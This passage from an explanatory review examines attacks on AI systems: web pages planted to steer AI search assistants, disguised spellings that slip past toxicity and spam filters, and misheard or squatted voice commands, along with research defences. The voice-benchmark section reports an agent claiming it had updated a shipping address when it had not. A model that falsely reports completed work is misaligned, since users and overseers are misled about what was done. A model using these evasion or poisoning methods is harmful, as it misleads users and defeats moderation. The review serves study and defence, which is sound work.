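Deleting planted pages doesn't immediately remove their effect. The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but the Chinese assistant Doubao was still citing the ones on the invented concept when the test ended four days later. An operator that relied on publishing platforms to remove false posts would also have to clear its own stored copies.

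The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented medical imaging technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts about it on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated planted details that no AI search service had produced before the purchase. This shows that paid promotion of this kind can work, but one purchase isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

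None of these experiments involved a real product, and the invented subjects had little or no competition, so the results are little evidence of whether a few posts could change the answer to a popular question such as which phone to buy. Liu and colleagues cite the services' use of some of the opinion articles as sources to argue that the effect extends beyond obscure subjects. But only three of the 85 answers counted for that subject contained a planted detail, so there is hardly any evidence that the articles changed the content of the answers.

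### A paid network in China

*GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real brands. The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They searched those accounts' other articles for the names of paying clients, used the names to find more accounts, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs of coordination: promoting several clients, sharing titles with other accounts, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

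The search found 3,755 accounts on the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Baidu's Baijiahao and 360kuai. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them, which had published about 466,000 apparent advertisements, nearly all for ordinary goods and services. On Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, so its articles can't have been meant mainly for human subscribers. In 2025, more than half of the advertisements from the network's main Bilibili accounts were written as answers to shopping questions, often with the client ranked first.

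These totals are estimates. The researchers labelled most of the advertisements by the format of their titles or with a trained classifier, and a human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of a small sample. The test of the account rule was weaker because its sample of 72 accounts included only seven ordinary ones. The rule accepted 60 accounts that the annotator judged to belong to the network, but it also accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts.

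### Three ways to count cited pages

In October 2026, the researchers asked nine AI assistants to recommend products or services in nine categories where the network had clients. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve, and Tang and colleagues counted the network's share in three ways:

- The strict count includes only pages written by a known network account. It came to 4.5%.
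- The extended count adds apparent copies on other sites, which the researchers identified by a matching title or an author's name. It came to 7.2%.
- The broad count adds every page that names the client. It came to 20%.

The broad count includes honest coverage, such as an independent review of a client's bicycles, so it is an upper limit on the network's share. The strict count misses copies on sites the researchers didn't search. Some of the strict matches were genuine news outlets, and removing the doubtful pages lowered the first two figures to 3.9% and 5.8%.

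The researchers also separately tested whether the answers named the network's clients. They chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns, asked one shopping question for each, and compared how often the answers named the client with how often they named the leading brand in its category. The table combines the two tests, which used different questions. Metaso gave too few answers for the second test.

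| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
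| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Wenxin cited the network far more than the others, mainly because it drew 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which Baidu also owns. Except for Metaso, the other assistants mostly reached the network through copies on news portals and similar sites. The ChatGPT row covers GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 2024 models that the researchers accessed through an outside search service, so it may not match what ChatGPT users saw in October 2026.

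### Why 52% does not measure an effect

The assistants named the client in 52% of all answers in the second test and the category leader in 68%. These figures don't show that the network's articles had any effect on its clients' visibility.

Tang and colleagues have no figures from before the campaigns and no comparison group of equally well-known brands that bought no articles, so they can't tell how often the assistants would have named the clients anyway. Suppose the assistants named a bicycle brand in 52% of answers after it hired the network. The campaign could have added 47 percentage points if the rate was 5% beforehand, but at most two if it was already 50%. The category leader can't serve as the comparison, because its rate only shows how often the assistants name a famous brand.

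The gap between 52% and 68% is uncertain because the 334 answers came from only 14 questions, and answers to the same question tend to be alike. When the researchers allowed for this, the plausible difference between clients and leaders ranged from 37 points in the leaders' favour to 7 points in the clients' favour.

In the first test, the assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it, and in 15% of the rest. This difference isn't proof that the network's articles caused the recommendations either, because a popular brand would appear on more web pages and in more answers even without the network. Among the 14 clients, those with more articles weren't named more often. The articles could still have had an effect, because all 14 clients had large campaigns and the weakest brands may have bought the most articles.

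The best evidence that the network's wording reached users is the phrase "one king and four queens", a hierarchy in which its accounts had promoted a client's bicycle brand as the "king". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers and cited an article from the network in one of them. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and described the client's title as commercial promotion. The phrase works much like the planted details in the Fudan test, except that the researchers don't know where it originated, and Wenxin might have recommended the brand without it.

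In 19 of 25 answers about whether a stock-advice firm was reliable, the assistants mentioned that regulators had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending it. Planted pages may have less influence where an official record contradicts them.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by publishing pages about a randomly chosen half of a group of similar small brands, then comparing how often AI systems named each half before and after publication. The Cornell Tech and Fudan studies could attribute mentions and planted details to their own text because it described things that didn't exist or included details found nowhere else.

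### Filtering sources and text

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can write. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM, which necessarily stopped an attack that used only those sites. The average report shrank from 547 words to 514 and cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9. The average score from a language model grader fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale.

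The paper describes this as a loss of quality, but the measured loss was tiny. The researchers reply that their measures are not very sensitive to where the information came from. A report on cancelling a broadband contract could lose the first-hand accounts that made it useful and still score well for coverage and depth. Readers who had tried to follow the advice would be better judges than a language model. The test also covered only one agent, and an agent that retrieved fewer pages might lose more quality.

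A list of blocked sites would not have stopped Germain, who used his own website, and it would probably have missed many of the Chinese network's copies on news portals. To exclude a few bad contributions to Reddit or Wikipedia, it would also have to block the entire site.

Filtering individual passages is more selective but harder. One standard method removes text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict, because some older attacks produced garbled strings of words. It would have done more harm than good here, because the planted text was smoother than what real Reddit users write. Having a language model check each passage from a public site would add 7–11% to the number of model calls. Zhang and colleagues report this increase but not how much planted text the check would catch, so their tests don't fully support their conclusion that no defence works without reducing quality.

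They also argue that checking finished reports is ineffective, because reports containing a planted recommendation closely resembled clean ones. However, they compared each attacked report with a clean report on the same question, while their baseline compared clean reports on different questions about the same topic, so the attacked pairs were bound to look more alike. A fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. Even so, one extra sentence in a long report would be hard to detect this way, and the operator of a real system has no clean copy for comparison.

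Tang and colleagues recommend looking at the accounts behind the pages. A platform could look for accounts that promote unrelated clients or copy each other's titles, and twenty articles from a coordinated network should count as one source. Liu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to very recent posts from sites that anyone can join, and limiting how much any one site contributes to an answer. Both of these proposals could also remove good sources, particularly on breaking news and specialist subjects. Nobody has tested either team's measures on a working system.

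### Spam rules and advertising law

Search Engine Journal reported that Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Google also advises website owners that inauthentic mentions of a product are less helpful than they might seem, because its ranking systems favour high-quality content and other systems block spam. The policy gives Google a stated basis for acting against planted pages, but Google still has to detect them.

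There is no good evidence yet of how well the policy works. The Fudan tests ended before the clarification. The study of the Chinese network tested Google's services five months after the clarification. By the extended count, 3% of the pages cited by AI Overviews and 5% of those cited by AI Mode came from the network. Nobody had measured those shares before May, so they could be an improvement.

China approaches the problem partly through advertising law. Tang and colleagues explain that its Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable as such, and that a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to unlabelled promotion online. An article that secretly promotes a client can therefore break the rule even if everything in it is true. Investigators can avoid some arguments about accuracy, but they still have to prove that someone paid for the article.

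Enforcement in China increased in 2026. On 15 March, a consumer-rights programme on national television showed a generative engine optimisation (GEO) service getting major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a campaign against the misuse of AI. In September, it named malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning.

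The network seems to have adapted. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of advertisements on its main Bilibili accounts that were rankings fell from 50% to 18%, while the share with titles phrased as buyers' questions rose from 14% to 22%. The bicycle brand's campaign kept its rankings until September, then dropped most of them within days. Many of the replacements posed as corrections that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. The change came around the time of the regulator's announcement, but the researchers can't tell whether the announcement caused it or the client ordered something different.

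The number of Bilibili accounts publishing advertisements each month did not fall after the television programme. In October, eight of the nine assistants still cited pages that the researchers could trace to the network by author or title.

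## Disguised spelling in spam and toxicity filters

Spam and abusive messages have to get past a filter. Senders often find out when the filter has blocked a message, and they can change the spelling and try again. The new spelling has to hide the offending word from the filter but stay readable to the recipient.

### Perspective's scores in 2017

In February 2017, Google and its Jigsaw unit launched Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Its developers counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. They trained the model on comments that panels of ten people had rated. The New York Times planned to use the scores to flag comments for its moderators.

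That same month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested the service through its public demonstration page, which showed a score for any phrase a visitor typed. They misspelled the insulting words in nine toxic phrases that the page offered as examples. Separately, they negated the insults without changing the spelling. The table shows four of the nine phrases.

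| Insult | Change in spelling | Original score | Misspelled | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | Doubled letter ("idiiot") | 84% | 20% | 73% |
| "stupid" | Added dot ("st.upid") | 86% | 2% | 74% |
| "stupid" | Swapped letters ("stuipd") | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| "screw you" | Spaces between letters | 79% | 17% | 68% |

Across all nine phrases, the scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20% after misspelling, but only to 65–84% after negation. The model seems to have reacted more to the insulting words than to the meaning of the sentence, which would explain both kinds of error.

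Nine phrases altered by hand are too few to give a success rate. Random misspellings did less damage than these deliberate changes. Perspective was fairly robust to random changes to toxic words, and it gave most misspelled or meaningless words a score of 34%. But an attacker can keep trying, and a disguise that worked in one phrase usually worked in others. Hosseini and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could build a dictionary of disguises instead of testing every new comment.

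They suggested three defences: training the model on misspelled insults, running a spell checker first, and temporarily blocking users who fail the filter several times. Blocking users would have done little to stop someone who practised on the demonstration page and posted only the version with a low score.

### A new model, then closure

Jigsaw later replaced the model with a multilingual one that processes individual characters instead of a fixed list of word pieces. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) report that the new model outperformed strong alternatives in tests that included disguised but readable text.

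Outside tests of the new model have mostly concerned meaning rather than spelling. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) found "troubling shortcomings" on their own benchmark of toxic language. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) found that Perspective classified all nine phrases from 2017 as toxic in their original form, but the paper is about negation and doesn't show whether the misspelled versions would still evade detection.

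According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026 because demand for a standalone tool has fallen. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) points out that researchers had built the service into their benchmarks, and urges Google to release the model's weights where it has the right to. Without the weights, outsiders won't be able to repeat any of these tests.

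### How RETVec encodes a word

Hosseini and colleagues doubted that anyone could train a filter on every variant of every word. Google's RETVec (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead deals with spelling before the text reaches the classifier. It is a text vectorizer, which turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector) for the classifier.

RETVec first looks up the Unicode number of each character in a word, up to 16 characters, and writes each number as 24 binary digits. The letter "i", for example, is number 105, or 1101001 in binary, with zeros filling the remaining places. Sixteen characters of 24 digits each make 384 digits per word. Because RETVec has no fixed vocabulary, it can encode any string, including one nobody has written before.

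These digits alone are a poor measure of how similar two words are. In "idiiot", the extra letter shifts the "o" and the "t" one place, so half of the six positions no longer match "idiot". A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters therefore converts the 384 digits into 256 numbers that change much less when the spelling changes.

To train this network, the researchers collected 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages and added random strings equal to 10% of that number. They made 20 copies of each and put typos into 16 of them. The 22 kinds of typo included missing letters, swapped neighbouring letters, added punctuation and lookalike letters, and affected at most a quarter of a word's length. Every training batch contained pairs of copies of the same word. Training moved the vectors for each pair closer together and the vectors for different words further apart.

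After this training, "idiiot" should have a vector close to that of "idiot", so a classifier that recognises one has a good chance of recognising the other. The network learns this without information about which words are insults. But RETVec encodes one word at a time, so if a sender puts spaces between the letters of a word, the classifier probably receives a series of one-letter words.

Bursztein and colleagues tested a small version of BERT on a public set of news articles, using three attacks that alter characters. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time on average when the model used SentencePiece, a standard vectorizer that splits words into pieces. They succeeded 44.8% of the time when it used RETVec, and accuracy under attack was 51.7%. Random typos did much less harm. Three kinds of model that used RETVec still classified 81.2% of the articles correctly on average when every word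 contained a typo.

### What changed in Gmail

Google also used RETVec in Gmail's spam classifier, and its account is a rare company report on robustness work in a live product. Google (2023) announced that replacing the classifier's previous vectorizer with RETVec had improved spam detection by 38%, cut the false positive rate (genuine emails labeled as spam) by 19.4% and reduced the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%.

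Bursztein and colleagues report what seems to be the same 38% as the share of previously missed spam that RETVec caught in their test. This raised the share of all spam caught by about 0.51 percentage points, so the old version must have missed about 0.51 ÷ 0.38 = 1.3% of spam, and the new one about 0.8%. For every 1,000 spam messages sent, about eight got through instead of 13. A 38% rise in the detection rate itself is less plausible, because the old classifier would have had to miss more than a quarter of all spam.

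The announcement and the paper may describe different tests. The paper held the false positive rate at 0.80% and reports a 30% cut in the model's response time, while the announcement reports a fall in false positives. Both sets of figures are Google's own, and those in the paper come from an internal dataset. The figures don't show how much of the gain came from handling disguised spelling better, because RETVec also did slightly better than other vectorizers on ordinary text. They also don't show how well the filter held up once spammers had time to adapt.

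### BODEGA and larger models

Misinformation filters also face authors who revise and resubmit, but a misleading article may not contain any one word that gives it away. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark called BODEGA to test these filters. It covers four tasks:

- Hyperpartisan news: deciding whether a whole article comes from a strongly biased outlet.
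- Propaganda: deciding whether a sentence uses a propaganda technique.
- Fact-checking: deciding whether a passage from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim.
- Rumours: deciding whether a Twitter thread began with a rumour.

The researchers ran eight attacks on four models, with about 400 texts per task. Most of the attacks replace words, including TextFooler, but one called DeepWordBug alters characters and another, SCPN, paraphrases the whole text. Each altered text gets a combined score:

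BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier changes its answer and 0 if it doesn't. A separate model estimates semantic similarity, from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text. For example, BERT-ATTACK, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, flipped 83% of the fact-checking answers. Its successful texts had an average semantic similarity of 0.72 and an average character similarity of 0.95, so its score was about 0.83 × 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.57.

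The combined score penalises attacks that change the text too much. SCPN flipped 82% of the news classifications but scored 0.00 because its paraphrases barely resembled the articles. DeepWordBug, which disguises spelling, kept its texts close to the originals but was a weaker attack on these classifiers than BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words. DeepWordBug flipped only 19–33% of answers, compared with 62–90% for BERT-ATTACK.

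A high score doesn't guarantee that an example is valid, since a tiny edit can change whether a claim is true. One attack made a true claim false by changing a film's date from 1986 to 1987, so the classifier was right to change its answer. Przybyła and colleagues inspected 80 of the highest-scoring examples from one attack and found that 17.5% had changed the meaning substantially.

The next table shows the best attack's score against each model when the goal was to pass off unreliable text as credible. A lower score means a more robust model. BiLSTM is a small, older kind of network. The two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, are open language models that Google released in 2024.

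| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

BERT was more robust than both Gemma models on every task except news, and Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer, larger models are usually more vulnerable. But when any change of answer counted as a successful attack, the larger Gemma model beat BERT on news and propaganda, roughly matched it on rumours and did worse on fact-checking. The researchers also trained Gemma, unlike BERT, with a method that adjusts only a small part of the model. Size therefore wasn't the only difference, though the results do show that a larger model isn't automatically more robust.

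BODEGA also gives attackers more help than a real platform would. They can see the classifier's scores and make unlimited attempts. BERT-ATTACK used an average of 910 queries per news article.

### Real disguises on commercial services

A dictionary of disguises reduces the number of attempts needed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, collected disguises that people already use. Their annotators examined 2,000 messages in English and Chinese and judged 1,476 toxic, counting spam and pornography as toxic. Of these, 121 contained deliberate disguises. More than a third of the disguised messages used words that sound alike, such as "dye" for "die".

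The researchers wrote software to make eleven kinds of change based on these messages, and applied the changes to messages that a filter had already caught. Each change should leave a message as toxic as before, so the filter makes an error if it lets the altered message through. They submitted each altered message only once, without searching for a better disguise. The table gives the error rates for abusive messages on Perspective and on services from the Chinese companies Baidu and Huawei.

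| Change | Perspective | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike characters | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Inserted symbol | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Inserted or repeated letter | 72.7% | 12.1% | 56.2% |
| Swapped letters | 64.3% | 10.2% | 54.8% |
| Word that sounds alike | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
| Abbreviation | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% |
| Space inside a word | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Perspective received English messages and the other two services received Chinese ones, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Baidu and Huawei caught nearly every message with an inserted symbol or space, probably because they remove these first; Baidu has a patent on removing unusual characters. Perspective still missed more than half of the messages with an inserted symbol, a trick that Hosseini and colleagues had used six years earlier. However, Wang and colleagues may have tested the model that Jigsaw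 replaced in 2022.

The highest rate, 83.9%, is the most doubtful because the software abbreviated English words to their first letters, and a single letter may not be recognisable as an insult. Two annotators rated altered messages 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity on average, but this average covers all eleven kinds of change, not just abbreviation.

Disguised characters also remain a problem for language models used as moderators. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested such models on Chinese messages with altered characters. Disguising only the key words hurt performance more than disguising only the rest of the message, and disguising everything hurt it most. Characters borrowed from other scripts were especially hard for the models when they received the message as text instead of an image.

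### The cost to innocent writers

Wang and colleagues also retrained a BERT filter on disguised abuse. Before retraining, its error rates on altered messages ranged from 12.0% to 81.4%. Afterwards, none exceeded 5.9%, and accuracy on ordinary messages fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

This apparent gain in robustness, with almost no drawback, may be misleading because the researchers added 300 disguised messages to the training data and labelled every one as toxic. A filter could do well on their test by treating odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse. It could then wrongly flag harmless messages from people who write in a second language, use dialect spellings or stretch words for emphasis. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to disguise harmless messages in the same ways and check that the filter let them through.

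Perspective had already learned a shortcut of this kind. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most of Perspective's training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to associate such mentions with toxicity. Perspective had improved a lot by 2020, but the problem persists across the industry. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with five million queries and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services blocked too many replies to hate speech and too many reclaimed slurs, yet missed hateful messages in coded language.

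Cleaning up the text before classifying it can cause false positives too. Hosseini and colleagues warned that running a spell checker first might increase false positives. A filter that ignored every space would find "idiot" in "did I otherwise".

Even a low false positive rate can affect many people, because most messages are harmless. At the 0.80% rate in Google's test, someone who received 1,000 genuine emails would find about eight of them in the spam folder. Lowering the rate by 19.4% would reduce that number to between six and seven.

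Suppose a news site receives 100,000 comments and 2% of them are abusive. If 8% of the abusive comments are disguised, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, the site receives 160 disguised abusive comments. Its filter misses them all, so the operator adds a rule that catches three-quarters of them but raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. The table compares the rule's effect on the site with its effect in a laboratory test that contains equal numbers of abusive and harmless comments.

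| | Laboratory test | News site |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless comments | 1,000 | 98,000 |
| Extra abusive comments blocked | 60 | 120 |
| Extra harmless comments blocked | 5 | 490 |

The rule blocks 12 extra abusive comments for every extra harmless one in the laboratory, but on the site it blocks about four extra harmless comments for every extra abusive one. BODEGA's datasets, in which 29–51% of the texts are unreliable, are closer to the laboratory column. MTTM's main tests used only toxic messages, so they couldn't measure false positives.

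Better encoding can reduce both kinds of error, as Google reports for RETVec, whereas lowering a filter's threshold reduces one and increases the other. Przybyła and colleagues suggest using classifiers to rank texts for human moderators to check, and leaving the final decision to the moderators. On the invented news site, moderators would have to read 610 more comments to find 120 abusive ones, but they would not need to remove any of the 490 innocent ones.

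## Voice assistants: misheard commands and repeated falsehoods

The software that turns speech into text for a voice assistant can get words wrong, and an attacker may be able to predict or cause these errors. Attackers can't disguise spelling as they can in written text, because speech has no spelling. An assistant that answers questions about the news can also repeat a false claim, even when it transcribes the request perfectly.

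### How one wrong word changes an action

Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, use the request "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street" as an example. A speech recogniser typically chooses each word based on both how well it fits the sound and how likely it is to follow the words before it. The second estimate corrects many errors, but it doesn't help much here because "fifty Oak Street" is as plausible as "fifteen Oak Street".

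A traditional assistant then matches the transcript against templates of known commands to find the intent (sending a package) and fill the address slot, and an application places the order.

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words missing + words added) ÷ words spoken

These invented transcripts of the eight-word request show how little the score reveals about the action:

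| Transcript | Word error rate | Likely action |
|---|---|---|
| "Send the package to fifteen Oak Street" | 25% | Correct delivery |
| "Please send a package to fifty Oak Street" | 12.5% | Delivery to the wrong address |
| "Please send a message to fifteen Oak Street" | 12.5% | No delivery |

A transcript with more errors can do less harm than one with fewer, because the effect of an error depends on which word it changes. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured this effect in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* by making matched changes to different words in each of 594 spoken requests. Changing a number or a negation such as "not" lowered the share of correct actions by 21.9–25.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4–2.9 points for control edits.

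They also found that perfect transcripts led to correct actions 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.9–74.9% for transcripts from three speech recognisers. Recognition errors lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, but nearly 18% of actions were wrong even with perfect transcripts.

An assistant can prevent a wrong delivery by asking the user to repeat the number. Ivry and colleagues propose counting a wrong order as a failure even if the assistant later cancels it, and doing the same for a lucky guess at a missing number. In their hypothetical example, eight of ten conversations end with the right delivery, but the assistant breaks a rule in two of those eight. They also count the extra replies the user has to give, because an assistant that questioned every request would make few mistakes but be tiresome to use.

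### Nonsense phrases that worked as commands

Speech recognisers tend to match any speech-like sound to real words. In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018) said "voo terg spron" to the assistant three times and got the transcripts "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". They then looked for nonsense that the assistant would transcribe as a command but people would not understand.

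The researchers took five commands, including "turn on light" and "what's my name", and changed the consonants at the start of each word to make nonsense that rhymed with the original. They recorded a speech synthesiser reading the nonsense and fed the recordings directly to the assistant as audio files. It took about 2,000 tests to find three that worked for each command. They also found 15 nonsense versions of the wake phrase "Hey Google".

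The attack was much less effective through a microphone. The researchers combined each wake phrase with each command and played all 225 combinations from a phone. Four worked, but not reliably when replayed. One turned on a light, and the other three turned it red.

For this attack to be valid, people must *not* understand the words, which is the opposite of the requirement for TextFooler. Seventeen native English speakers listened to 12 of the successful clips. Three recognised "turn on light" in one clip, and nobody recognised a command in any other. These results contradict the paper's discussion, which states that no listener heard a command.

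The recogniser's predictions about word order may have helped the attack. Once the recogniser had transcribed one nonsense word as "turn", it would have been more likely to transcribe the next ones as the rest of a command. The later stages also accepted inexact commands, and switched off a light when the transcript read "turns off the light".

Bispham and colleagues distinguish their attacks from others that hide commands in noise or in sounds people can't hear. Those attacks target the audio signal instead of the words.

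### Alexa skills named after mishearings

An attacker can also exploit mishearings without playing any sound near the victim. In skill squatting, the attacker publishes an Alexa skill whose name matches a common mistranscription of another skill's name. A user who asks for the real skill may then get the attacker's.

In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) looked for predictable errors by building a skill that returned Alexa's transcript of whatever it received. They used 11,460 recordings of 60 Americans saying 188 single words, and submitted each recording 50 times because Alexa's transcripts varied. Alexa transcribed 68.9% correctly. The figure would probably be higher for whole sentences, since words like "sail" and "sale" sound the same and can only be told apart by context.

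Twenty-four words were especially useful to an attacker because Alexa got each of them wrong more than half the time, and more than half of each word's errors produced the same wrong word. "Coal", for example, usually became "call".

The researchers then identified predictable errors from half of the speakers and tested them on the other half, using 27 pairs of skills with names such as "Coal" and "Call". The attacker's skill opened at least once for 25 pairs. It opened more than half the time for 18 of them and between 3% and 27% of the time for the other seven. The attack failed for two pairs, including the one with "Loud", because Alexa treated "louder" as an instruction to raise the volume.

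Some errors mainly affected particular groups of speakers. A skill named "Feed" intercepted 59.0% of requests for "Fade" from Mid-Atlantic speakers, compared with 14.7% overall. Each region had only ten speakers, but the difference shows how an average can hide a serious risk to one group.

Kumar and colleagues ran these tests in a private developer environment and didn't publish the skills, so the results don't show whether Amazon's certification would have rejected the names, or how Alexa would have chosen among the roughly 23,000 distinct names in its public store.

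Researchers found 381 pairs of existing skills whose names Alexa seemed likely to confuse. A reviewer of "Phish Geek", a skill about the band Phish, complained that it gave facts about fish, probably because Alexa had opened "Fish Geek" instead. The researchers had no clear evidence that anyone had chosen such a name to deceive users.

### Commands that people misremember

Users can also reach the wrong skill even when Alexa transcribes every word correctly. In *Life after Speech Recognition*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) asked 40 people to repeat the names and commands of real Alexa skills from memory. 119 of the 312 usable recordings failed to produce the intended result.

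The researchers transcribed 109 of these failed commands and had a speech synthesiser read them clearly to Alexa. Of these, 84 still failed, mostly because people had said something slightly different from what the skill required. For example, one participant asked for "Airport Security Line Waiting Time" when the skill was named "Airport Security Line Wait Times". People who used a skill every day would probably make fewer of these mistakes than the participants.

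The Texas A&M team built LipFuzzer to find such phrases automatically. Fuzzing means giving a program many altered inputs to find ones it handles badly. Random changes would mostly produce phrases that nobody says, so LipFuzzer uses a statistical model of common slips in pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar. It uses recordings of volunteers to estimate how likely each slip is and discards the unlikely ones. Alexa misinterpreted 59.5% of the remaining phrases in the team's tests.

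LipFuzzer flagged 26,790 of 32,892 Alexa skills as potentially vulnerable. The researchers checked 1,000 Alexa skills on a real device and reported that 715 were vulnerable, along with 59 of 200 Google Assistant applications. However, they counted a reply such as "I can't find that skill" as proof of a vulnerability. That reply means only that an attacker could try to register the misspoken name, so the 71.5% rate for Alexa measures opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks.

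Google's lower figure may be partly due to its more tolerant matching. Google Assistant always accepted small errors in a name, whereas Alexa required a nearly exact name when a user installed a skill. Tolerant matching leaves fewer unclaimed phrases for squatters to register, but it also makes an assistant more likely to act on a garbled transcript, as in the nonsense attack.

In a small live test, the team uploaded four skills to the Alexa store that imitated a banking skill of their own. Alexa opened three of the four imitations in response to recordings of 30 people asking for the original. The paper doesn't report how many people reached an imitation.

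### What vendors changed

Amazon made skill squatting easier in 2017, when it stopped requiring users to enable a skill before using it. Kumar and colleagues reported their attack to Amazon and suggested checking during certification whether each new skill's name sounds like an existing one. Amazon seemed to have no such check in 2018, and neither squatting study reports a fix.

Outside researchers were still working on the problem in 2022. The defence in *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) secured 90.83% of the skills a user would need, but it would wrongly accept about one in five skills that it should block (a false acceptance rate of 19.83%).

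The technology has since changed more than the published defences have. Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant, runs on a large language model, and some voice systems now process speech directly without producing a transcript. The particular mishearings found in 2018 may no longer occur. But without a transcript, testers have a harder time telling whether a wrong action began with a misheard word or with bad reasoning.

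### Clean and altered speech in newer benchmarks

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight. The callers were simulated and had synthetic voices. An agent passed a task only if it left the company's database in the correct state, so an agent that was polite but made the wrong booking failed.

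The voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean speech and 26–38% under realistic conditions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text, but it could reason at length before replying. GPT-4.1, a text model without that ability, completed 54%, close to the best voice agent on clean speech. Much of the gap between GPT-5 and the voice agents may therefore come from GPT-5's reasoning rather than from the agents mishearing speech.

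The researchers tested each change in conditions separately on the 114 retail tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise and a poor connection | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Differences of four points, including xAI's apparent improvement with interruptions, amount to about five tasks and could be due to chance. xAI's 18-point loss with varied accents is less likely to be chance, although real speakers might give different results from synthetic ones.

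Many calls failed at the identity check because the agent got a name or email address wrong, even after the caller had spelled it out. In another call, the agent said it had updated a shipping address without doing so. *From Text to Voice* (2026), which converts written tests of tool use into speech, also found that models often chose the right kind of action but filled in the wrong details. It concludes that better speech recognition alone may not close the performance gap between voice and text.

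Agents also responded to sounds that weren't meant for them. OpenAI's agent ignored only 6% of coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people, while xAI's, the best of the three, ignored 57%. This could let a third person influence a user's request, and *Still Between Us?* (2026) tests how voice assistants handle such interruptions.

Timing can cause errors too. If a user says "fifty, sorry, fifteen", an assistant that acts too soon will use the wrong number. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) uses recordings of real people to test such corrections, along with false starts, pauses and hesitations.

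Most of these alterations happen by accident in ordinary speech so, like random typos, they don't test how well a system resists an attacker who can search for the worst case. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because its more than 6,000 synthetic requests, in English and six Indian languages, include adversarial safety tests. Every model struggled with the safety tests.

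### False claims spoken aloud

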